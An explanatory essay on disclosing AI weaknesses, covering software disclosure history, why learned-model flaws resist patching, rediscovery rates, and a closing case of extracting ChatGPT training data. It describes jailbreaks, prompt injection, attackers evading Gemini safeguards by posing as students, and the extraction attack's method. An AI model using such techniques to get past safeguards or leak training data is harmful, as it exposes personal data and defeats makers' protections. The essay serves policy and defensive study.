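# Disclosing the weaknesses of AI systems when adversaries can read the disclosure

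## Why disclosing a weakness is hard, and what software security learned

In computer security, disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a system. This is hard because the people who need the information and the people who would misuse it can often read the same page. Suppose a tester finds that an image recogniser, a program that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs, misses many of them when there is snow on the ground. The officer who relies on the program needs to know this, and so does the office that is about to buy more copies. But anyone who wants to move trucks unseen could also use the information, with no technical skill, by waiting for snow. The tester has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail.

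A failure mode is a describable condition under which a system gives wrong, unsafe or forbidden results. Snow is one for this recogniser. An overseer is anyone with a duty or a need to judge the system: a regulator, legislator, tester, buyer, commander, operator or the public. An adversary is anyone who would use knowledge of a failure mode to cause harm. The attack surface is every point where an adversary can try to make the system fail. For the recogniser, that means the scene in front of the camera, the camera, the pictures it was trained on and the ordinary software around it. An exploit is a working method that turns a weakness into an attack. The best-known attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One of those safeguards is often a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies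 as harmful.

In full disclosure, the tester publishes everything without waiting for a fix. In coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline, and the agreed period of silence in between is called an embargo. In restricted disclosure, the tester tells only chosen overseers and plans no full public account. People who find bugs in ordinary software have argued over these choices for almost forty years.

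### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, spread through the network that preceded today's internet and crippled it within a day. Two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, led the response over 72 hours, while people at several universities analyzed the worm's code. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* dates the founding of a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, to 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced the team publicly in December and placed its coordination center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The center's jobs included serving as a focal point for finding and repairing security vulnerabilities.

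Secrecy was the norm in those years. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) described in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, how the system worked once CERT existed. A researcher sent a bug to CERT, which verified it, alerted the vendor (the company that made the software), and published the details when a fix was ready. Because CERT published nothing until then, a vendor could keep a bug secret by never fixing it. Many bugs went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, posting their findings to open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors hurried to fix the bugs that everyone could now read about.

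Attackers also read the lists. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001), Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response center, blamed the practice of publishing flaws in detail for five computer worms that he said had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year. All five exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and even the file names. Publication had not pushed users into protecting themselves either, since few had installed the patches, which had been available for as long as a year. Culp added that an administrator can apply a fix without knowing how the flaw works, just as people with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause one.

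Schneier replied that vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal, and dismissed reports that explained the science but included no code as theoretical. He also argued that demonstration code was the only way to check that a patch had fixed the flaw. Culp's evidence shows that published exploits helped the worm writers, but it can't show how many flaws would have gone unfixed without publication, which was Schneier's concern.

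Culp and Schneier disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. Culp wanted researchers to go on publishing what a flaw affects and what users can do about it. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, "that cannot be easily fixed" and whose exploitation would do serious harm. In 2001 such flaws were a small exception to the general rule of publishing.

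Software security settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline. CERT was already giving vendors 45 days when Project Zero, a team of Google security researchers, set the deadline that became the common reference point. The team dates from 2014, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. Google's researchers had tried letting vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the team's regularly updated FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero therefore gave every vendor 90 days and then published, whether or not a fix was ready. In February 2015, Google (2015) extended the rule to all its researchers, added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, and invited others to copy the policy verbatim.

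By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and disclosed only 95 of them before users had a patch, so vendors fixed about 95.5% in time. Deadlines in general probably work less well than this figure suggests, because some vendors, as Project Zero concedes, put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Project Zero made only ten exceptions in roughly 2,100 cases. One gave vendors 216 days to address Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in the design of computer processors.

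### Shorter deadlines for flaws that AI finds

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 days for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

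Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers bugs that Anthropic finds and reports by using its models on other people's software, mostly open-source programs. It does not cover flaws in the models themselves. A separate policy covers reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic, so the 30-day period in this policy does not apply to a person who jailbreaks Claude.

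The reasons still matter for AI weaknesses because they show what any embargo depends on. Anthropic argues that the old norms were based on the assumptions that repairs moved at human speed and that rediscovery, a second party finding the same flaw independently, was unlikely. Models can now help write the repair, and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported a recent example of rediscovery in which the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one.

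Project Zero had changed its disclosure policy three days before Anthropic did. It now publishes exactly 90 days after a report, and will shorten this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Natalie Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with language models can work back from a patch to the flaw almost at once, so the extra 30 days the team used to give users to install a patch no longer protect anybody. The team is shortening the deadline in stages as a concession to vendors, who warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that some companies would stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline.

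Anthropic gives the worst flaws the least time, while Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a date, because a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic's rule makes more sense if the aim is to direct maintainers' time, which is plainly scarce, to the worst flaws. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had reported to 680 open-source projects, of which it knew of 629 patched, or about one in eight. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, but bugs are clearly being found faster than they are fixed.

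So setting a short deadline is something of a bet that repairs will catch up. To reduce the risk, Anthropic sends a suggested patch where it can, agrees on a pace before sending a project a large batch of reports, and may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. It will negotiate a date for flaws that need a change to an internet standard, or that are in software as hard to update as critical infrastructure. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some of the serious flaws Anthropic is tracking have already gone unfixed for more than 90 days, three times the new limit.

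### How weaknesses in machine learning differ from bugs

All of this history assumes that a flaw is a mistake a programmer made in a particular place. Once somebody points it out, the programmer can correct it, the vendor can send the same correction to every customer, and a customer can tell from the version number whether the flaw is still there. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what happens to disclosure when those assumptions fail. It set out several of the differences between AI flaws and ordinary software flaws in the form that later writers have confirmed or corrected. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a thought experiment from 2020, had already raised the question. It imagined giving flaws in machine learning entries in CVE, the public numbered list of known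 software flaws, and noted that the researchers who knew about such flaws had no clear way to reach the people running the systems.

The recogniser learned from examples, so no line of code tells it to ignore trucks in snow. It works at some rate in some conditions and at a lower rate in others, so the tester has to establish a rate to show that it has a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses one vehicle in ten in clear weather, and that it misses four in a set of 20 snowy pictures with one vehicle in each. That is double the usual rate, but a recogniser that snow didn't affect at all would do at least that badly about 13% of the time by chance. With 40 misses in 200 pictures the rate is the same, but chance is no longer a believable explanation. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) gives two main reasons why the software routine doesn't transfer neatly to learned models.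 The first is that a flaw in such a model has to pass a threshold of statistical validity before it counts as a flaw. The second is that many of the problems people care about in these models, such as bias, aren't security vulnerabilities in the accepted sense. The snow problem might not be one either, because nobody has attacked anything.

Testers may also be unable to publish even a short summary of some weaknesses without helping an attacker. Project Zero can announce that it has reported a bug in some component of Android, and an attacker learns almost nothing, because all complex software has bugs and the hard part is finding this one. But an adversary who reads "the recogniser misses vehicles in snow" needs no further detail to exploit the weakness.

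Repairing an AI model is also difficult. Lohn and Hoffman's main example is the image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories and that an attacker can fool by adding a faint pattern of noise. The winning entry in one competition to fix this took extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%. The same kind of noise still fooled it more than half the time. Fixing one weakness can also create another. For example, a defence against tricks that hide a tank may make it easier to fool the model into detecting a tank that isn't there. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it decided that fixing the bug wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of a new training run.

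Later work has supported this pessimism. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Anusha Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) still saw little progress against doctored images after more than a decade of research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. Programmers learned long ago to stop SQL injection, a comparable attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. The NCSC's note *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains why this fix may never fully work for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

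Sinha and colleagues add a useful correction, which is that software has incurable flaws too. Spectre is one. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, by which networks tell each other where to send traffic; it is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. The industry lives with both by blocking the particular attacks it knows about and putting further defences around the weak part. Safety classifiers do the same sort of job for chatbots. So the difference is one of proportion, and what ordinary software treats as a rare exception looks closer to the normal case in machine learning. (If a developer has released the model itself for anyone to download, even partial repairs come too late for the copies already out there.)

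An embargo on a flaw that nobody can fix has no obvious end. In *Mind the Gap*, Lukas Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) call it an open question how responsible disclosure should work in such cases. They suggest that organisations pool harmful inputs and publish them in batches, so that makers have some time to harden their systems between rounds. Sinha and colleagues think unpatchable weaknesses may need longer timelines and more parties involved, even as deadlines for ordinary software are shrinking.

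Lohn and Hoffman drew a different lesson, which seems the most important one for the tester. If the maker can't do much about a weakness, the user has to act, and can do so only if told about it. The officer can have a person check every snowy picture, or bring in a second sensor. Culp's remark about the headache holds only if there is an aspirin. Without a fix, the people running the system do need to understand how it fails. Governments have sometimes withheld this kind of information. Lohn and Hoffman cite a British policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is insecure by design, on the ground that fixing a single hole in it brings no security benefit. If that policy were applied to machine learning, a great many users would never hear about the risks they are running.

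The CSET brief says less about how far a weakness spreads. In ordinary software, a flaw affects one program or the programs that share its code. Bieringer and colleagues observe that the known weaknesses of AI are largely independent of the model. Tampering with an input to change the output, for example, is a danger for practically any system that takes inputs, whatever algorithm it uses. If a rival company's recogniser learned from similar sunny photographs, it may well fail in snow too. A tester who reports the weakness to only one maker therefore leaves the other makers' customers unaware of it, but publishing it would alert adversaries who could exploit it in all the affected systems.

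This can be true even though Lohn and Hoffman themselves claim that a weakness can be unique to one user. A phone that unlocks by recognising a face adapts to its owner, so a trick that unlocks one phone may not work on another. A kind of attack may still work on nearly every model, even if a particular doctored picture fools only one. Sinha and colleagues propose keeping separate records for kinds of attack and for particular attacks, just as software security has one list for types of mistake and another for individual bugs.

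If every customer has adapted the same base model differently, it also means that nobody can tell from the version number who is exposed, and a repair that works for one customer may not work for another. How serious a weakness is also depends on where the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green, which is serious in a self-driving car but trivial at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. Since 2022, a great many people have started using chatbots through one company's servers, and a weakness in that shared model is much less specific to each user than in the phone example. But businesses that build their own products on top of such models are still in the position that Lohn and Hoffman described.

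Researchers disagree about whether AI needs a new system for reporting weaknesses. Bieringer and colleagues consider extending existing reporting schemes to AI "doomed to fail" and want an independent body to oversee the reporting of attacks on AI. Sinha and colleagues would rather extend what CERT and its successors have built, because attackers don't care whether the weakness they exploit is in the model or in the code around it. Many companies have not yet chosen either approach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports of any kind.

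The remaining question is whether to disclose the exploit, which was the subject of the 2001 quarrel. A security team can usually find out whether it has a known software bug by checking version numbers. With a learned model, the only way to find out may be to try the attack and see how often it works. Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted disclosures to include working demonstrations more often than they do for software. They thought the risk acceptable because such demonstrations rarely worked outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recogniser has to work from every angle and in all lighting, because a single clear frame is enough to reveal the launcher.

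This is the most outdated part of the brief, though it still holds for painted launchers. Bieringer and colleagues describe attacks on AI systems as increasingly common in practice, and an attack on a chatbot doesn't have to work in bad light or from an awkward angle. Project Zero defends publishing its demonstration code by arguing that an attacker would usually need to do a lot more work to turn it into a weapon. But a jailbreak is a piece of text, and an adversary can often paste in exactly the same text that lets an overseer confirm the weakness.

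## The case for publishing, for delay and for secrecy

People who would publish even a jailbreak, which attackers can copy as it stands, can draw on an argument much older than computers.

### Assuming that the enemy already knows

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that listed six requirements for a good cipher system. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system should not depend on secrecy and could "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Security should rest on the key alone, a short secret that users can change whenever they suspect it has been stolen.

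Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to treat their method as public while they create it, as Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out. It doesn't require them to publish the method, although people often quote it as a reason to publish everything.

A buyer could apply the same test to the recogniser that misses vehicles in snow, by asking whether it would still be good enough if every enemy driver knew about that weakness. If not, only secrecy protects it. But the comparison with ciphers is limited, because a stolen key is easy to replace and a recogniser's failure mode is not. A leak therefore does lasting damage, and a decision to publish is just as hard to reverse.

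Another argument for full disclosure is that the people keeping the secret may have incentives to hide too much. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. He argued that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same. When he later posted a new version to the Full Disclosure mailing list, a reader named Barry Fitzgerald sent a critique that Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, called "really thoughtful". Fitzgerald argued that citizens without access to their government's secrets are making decisions blindly. Fitzgerald's argument doesn't depend on publication reducing attacks. Even if publishing the snow problem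 made the recogniser somewhat less safe, voters would know about a weakness in a system they had paid for.

### When secrecy works

Swire himself belonged to neither camp. He began with two slogans, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships", and asked when each is right. His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts cases by two effects. Disclosure can tip off attackers about something they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Combining the two gives four types of case:

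| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The snow problem belongs at the top right, because both the enemy driver and the officer would act on it. Neither slogan is right there.

Swire used the example of a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom, to judge how much a secret is worth. The pit is a good defence against a trespasser who comes once, but a poor one if trespassers can keep trying, learn from each attempt where the pit is, and tell their friends. Under those conditions, attackers soon find out whatever the defender is hiding, so publishing it reveals little.

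In much of computer security, attackers can try repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Swire imagined a programmer who booby-traps eleven of the twelve ways into a program, so that it freezes permanently when a hacker picks the wrong one. Those would be terrible odds for a burglar, but a hacker can open another copy and try again. Hidden cameras are an exception, because an intruder can come back many times without learning where they are.

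The chatbot and the recogniser differ sharply on the three conditions. Anyone with a chatbot account can try hundreds of phrasings, see immediately which one worked, and post it online. A driver hiding trucks from an aircraft may get only one try, and usually can't see whether it worked. By Swire's reasoning, a secret about a jailbreak should be short-lived, while one about how snow affects the recogniser might last for years.

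Security researchers on the mailing list were unimpressed by Swire's article. Dave Aitel, who worked at the security firm Immunity, dismissed it in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) as "academic fluff" by somebody who had never written an exploit. His main reason, which he gave a day later in *Security & Obscurity*, was that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". Hackers first look for a flaw in their own copy of a program, which they can reset as often as they like without the defender noticing, and then break into somebody else's machine. An attacker who gets only one try at the real target may therefore have practised many times already.

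Aitel mentioned web applications as one of the few exceptions, since researchers have to probe them on a computer they don't control. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is another, because the maker can watch every attempt and close the attacker's account. With a model that anyone can download, attackers can test their attacks in private. The enemy driver may be able to do the same by buying or training a recogniser similar to the army's and testing it on pictures of snow, so the secret about snow may not last as long as Swire's three conditions suggest.

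Adam Shostack, a security specialist, objected more mildly in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that estimating how much attackers learn from each attempt is harder than Swire had allowed. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, confident that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make.

Even so, Swire's model supports a strong case for restricted disclosure in some settings. He concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers and not defenders in the military, where commanders can verify who the defenders are and order them to change what they do. If one office buys the recogniser and forty crews use it, a tester can privately tell all forty crews everything they would have learned from publication, and the enemy has to find the weakness some other way.

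Telling defenders about a flaw without attackers finding out gets harder as more people need to know. Swire doubted that Microsoft could explain a flaw in its email program, Outlook, to thousands or even millions of authorised technicians without hackers hearing about it too. He thought disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to act. The businesses that build products on a popular language model fit that description well.

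Fitzgerald also thought Swire had exaggerated the distance between the two camps. Free software licences only require developers to show the code to people who receive the program. A similar rule for AI would entitle every buyer, but not the public, to a list of known failure modes. A free-software advocate could accept this form of restricted disclosure, but it wouldn't address Fitzgerald's own point about voters.

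### Whether AI gives attackers the advantage

Coordinated disclosure makes sense if there is a fix worth waiting for. In software there usually is, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explained in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A patch often takes only weeks to write, and it removes the flaw completely. Bugs are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers might well have found the flaw without help. Waiting for the patch before publishing gives defenders a head start and still informs everyone eventually.

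Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, worried that AI researchers were borrowing this conclusion without checking whether its premises held. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on computer security. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month, while OpenAI had delayed for several.

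Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the weakness is often a social habit, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is almost always useful. Software that detects fake voices would help, but it might have to monitor everybody's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

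Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that malicious actors would build the technology anyway. Some governments could, but many other groups have less talent and computing power. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. They suggested that researchers who justify publishing by saying that someone else soon will should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

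This argument is about attacks that use AI, and only part of it applies to attacks on AI systems. The part about repair applies best. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change could remove a weakness or whether the weakness is part of the system's foundations. In learned models, it is often part of the foundations. But they also ask how hard it is to spread a solution once it exists, and this is much easier for a hosted chatbot than for people's habit of trusting voices, because the chatbot's maker can add a safety classifier on the server and protect every user at once.

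Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who the defenders are needs more adjustment. They had in mind firms like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably discover the important results themselves, so they would learn little from publication. A regulator or an ordinary buyer is not in that position. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately left out the benefits of openness other than security, including the ability to hold laboratories to account. That is a large omission for overseers, and a policy based on the framework alone would probably keep too much secret.

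### Counting the days of exposure

How long to delay disclosure depends on how soon attackers would find the weakness themselves. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose that a researcher reports a flaw privately and the maker takes F days to fix it. Attackers rediscover the flaw at a constant rate of r per day. At r = 0.01 they have about a 1% chance of finding it on any given day, and would take 100 days on average. The chance that they have found it by day t is 1 - e^(-rt). Adding up this chance over all the days until the fix gives the expected number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and users are still unprotected:

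**Expected exposure = F - (1 - e^(-rF))/r**

Suppose instead that the researcher publishes immediately. Attackers start at once, but embarrassment pushes the maker to finish the fix in 10 days rather than 30, so exposure lasts 10 days whatever the value of r.

| Rediscovery rate per day | Average time to rediscovery | Exposure with a private report (fix in 30 days) | Exposure with publication (fix in 10 days) |
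|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 days | about 4 days | 10 days |
| 0.029 | about 34 days | about 10 days | 10 days |
| 0.1 | 10 days | about 20.5 days | 10 days |

Delay results in less expected exposure than publication only if attackers need more than about 34 days on average to rediscover the weakness. In the last row, publication does better only because it speeds up the repair. If the researcher could get the maker to finish in 10 days without publishing, expected exposure would fall to about 3.7 days, less than under either option. That is roughly what Anthropic and Project Zero hope to achieve with the shorter deadlines they have announced.

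The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The rate of rediscovery stays constant, and the private report doesn't leak.
- Attackers use the flaw as soon as they know about it.
- The fix works, and every user has it on the day it comes out.
- Every day of exposure does the same amount of harm.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. Publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once, whereas rediscovery may reveal it to only one, who has reasons to use it sparingly. Ten days of public exposure could therefore be much worse than twenty days in which a single attacker knows about the flaw. But users who have never heard of a flaw won't notice when somebody exploits it.

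The calculation changes if no fix exists. Without F, exposure has to be measured over a chosen period, say a year. If the researcher publishes, attackers know about the weakness for all 365 days. If the researcher keeps quiet, they know for about 268 days at r = 0.01 and about 355 days at r = 0.1. By this count, silence always reduces exposure, but never by more than 1/r days (100 days at the slow rate and 10 at the fast one), however long the weakness lasts.

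This leaves out the precautions users can take once they know. If the crews have a person check every snowy picture, they avoid some of the harm even though the recogniser hasn't improved. Over the year, publishing does less harm than silence if precautions prevent more than about 27% of the harm at the slow rate, or about 3% at the fast one. Telling only the crews is better still, provided that they don't leak it, since a leak has the same effect as a higher r. The recogniser will also miss vehicles in snow that nobody was trying to hide, so not telling the crews does harm from the first day.

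Sometimes users can do little about a weakness even when they know of it. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He saw no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that letting users decide for themselves is less empowering when they have no good options. Publication helped owners who could afford new locks, but for other owners its main effect may have been to inform more burglars.

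### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 put the rate of rediscovery well below the break-even point. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Exploits for these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. The chance that somebody else would independently discover one of the flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. A yearly chance of 5.7% gives an r of about 0.00016. At that rate, a 30-day embargo would add less than two hours of expected exposure.

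Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found rediscovery more common. They looked for flaws that two different parties had reported, using records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7%, and it ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version gave higher figures for the two browsers because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically and repeat reports from the same person.

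More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a second party found roughly 13% of the Android flaws in that month. If attackers were equally quick, r would be about 0.005 and a 30-day embargo would add around two days of exposure, which would still leave delay clearly the better choice.

Neither study measures the rate at which attackers find a flaw, which the formula requires. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported what they found, and RAND counted flaws that became public. Both counts leave out attackers who keep a flaw secret, so the true rates may be higher. The rate also probably isn't constant. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

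A low rate also leaves open what a government should do with a flaw it has found. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a program's developer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and police work. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) explains how low rates can support either choice. They may mean that flaws are so numerous that fixing one protects people only modestly, or that others are unlikely to find this one, and either would favour keeping it secret. But if the flaw is dangerous enough, even a small chance that an enemy has it too may be reason to tell the developer.

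These figures predate language models that can find bugs. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, told a security mailing list he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw a language model had found, and therefore to stop handling such flaws in secret. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that his team was already receiving duplicate reports from independent groups using these models while the first report was still under embargo.

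Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that when a tool finds a flaw, maintainers should treat it as already public, refuse the embargo and fix it in the open. They don't know who else has run the same tool and kept quiet about the result, and working in secret slows the repair. Stanley had been tempted by the same conclusion. This is probably the best current argument for full disclosure, because it doesn't depend on vendors being lazy or dishonest. If r is high and secrecy makes F longer, even a diligent maintainer does better without an embargo.

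The firm ROI AI objected that publishing the reports puts maintainers under pressure and helps attackers. It added that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that swamped maintainers have mostly stopped replying to bad reports. In an earlier message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg Dahlman (2026) made the more useful point that a bug found with a small free model on a desktop computer is very different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dahlman also thought that dropping embargoes would slow repairs by forcing maintainers to keep interrupting other work for emergencies.

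In the formula, Dahlman's distinction means that r should be high for cheap discoveries and low for expensive ones. r should also rise the longer a flaw stays unfixed, as cheaper models gain the ability to find it. Neither Lang's remark nor Anthropic's statement that it is seeing more rediscovery includes a number, so it isn't clear whether the rate for AI-found bugs has passed 0.029. The answer is easier when attackers are already known to have a flaw. Anthropic allows only seven days for a flaw that is being actively exploited, whatever its severity.

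Attackers have begun to search with the same tools. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, which accompanied a threat report in May 2026, described the first time Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

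These rates are all for software bugs. Jailbreaks are probably quicker to rediscover, because people can try them so easily, but this is inferred from Swire's model rather than measured.

### Whether attackers use what researchers publish

The formula also assumes that attackers read disclosures and act on them immediately. For software, there is good evidence that many do. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared real attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks across more targets, but the total volume of attacks stayed the same. The effect of full disclosure was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If that still holds, now is a bad time to publish flaws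 without a fix, because AI is finding so many of them.

The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner and comes from companies describing attacks on their own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described the jailbreak attempts the group had seen against Gemini, Google's chatbot, as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reported that there were only a "handful" of them. In one, a sophisticated hacking group copied public prompts into Gemini and added instructions for encoding the text of a file and writing it into a program. Gemini supplied harmless code for converting data from one format to another, but refused when the user asked for the same thing in a different programming language.

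So at least one capable adversary had collected published jailbreaks and tried them, with very little success. This is limited reassurance for people who publish, because Google can only count the attempts it detects, and a jailbreak that works well may look like an ordinary conversation. The report also dates from January 2025. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) was describing new malware that used AI during live operations, and by May 2026 its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale". Models have become far more capable since the January report, so a working jailbreak is now more useful to an attacker.

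Much of this activity doesn't depend on published jailbreaks, however. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* described a state-backed group that got around the safeguards by posing as students, which takes no knowledge of published research. Other attackers buy what they need. Google's summary of its February 2026 findings listed an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" in which services such as Xanthorox appear on illicit marketplaces. This market suggests that many people want a jailbreak but can't write one, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and a researcher who publishes a working prompt gives them one for free.

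The researcher also gives it to the maker, who can block it on the server the same day. Google's account doesn't establish why the copied prompts did so badly, but one plausible reason is that Google had read them too.

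## Two research attacks on chatbots, published after private notice

In 2023 and 2024, two overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, each found a way to extract information from OpenAI's models that the company wanted to keep private. Both groups told OpenAI privately and published about three months later, following the 90-day convention from software security. This process worked noticeably better for one weakness than for the other.

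### Making ChatGPT repeat its training data

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text and can reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This is a problem because the collection may include personal details, copyrighted books or documents that a company has licensed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much of this text an outsider could recover. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of web text from four public training sets as a stand-in. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row also appeared in that collection. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 50 tokens is about 38 words.)

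The usual test for memorisation feeds a model random snippets of web text and checks what it writes next. ChatGPT looked very safe on this test. Only 0.02% of its output belonged to memorised passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained to hold conversations. But the researchers found that one kind of repetitive request made gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, eventually stop following the request and produce unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data, and memorised text appeared about 150 times as often as in the usual test.

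The researchers spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. These figures are probably too low, because when the researchers searched the web by hand for text from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, while their own collection had matched only 70. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract over ten times as much.

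An overseer who tested only the finished product would have missed this, because training the model to behave like a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of the 1,000 longest passages they knew it had memorised. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sibling model.

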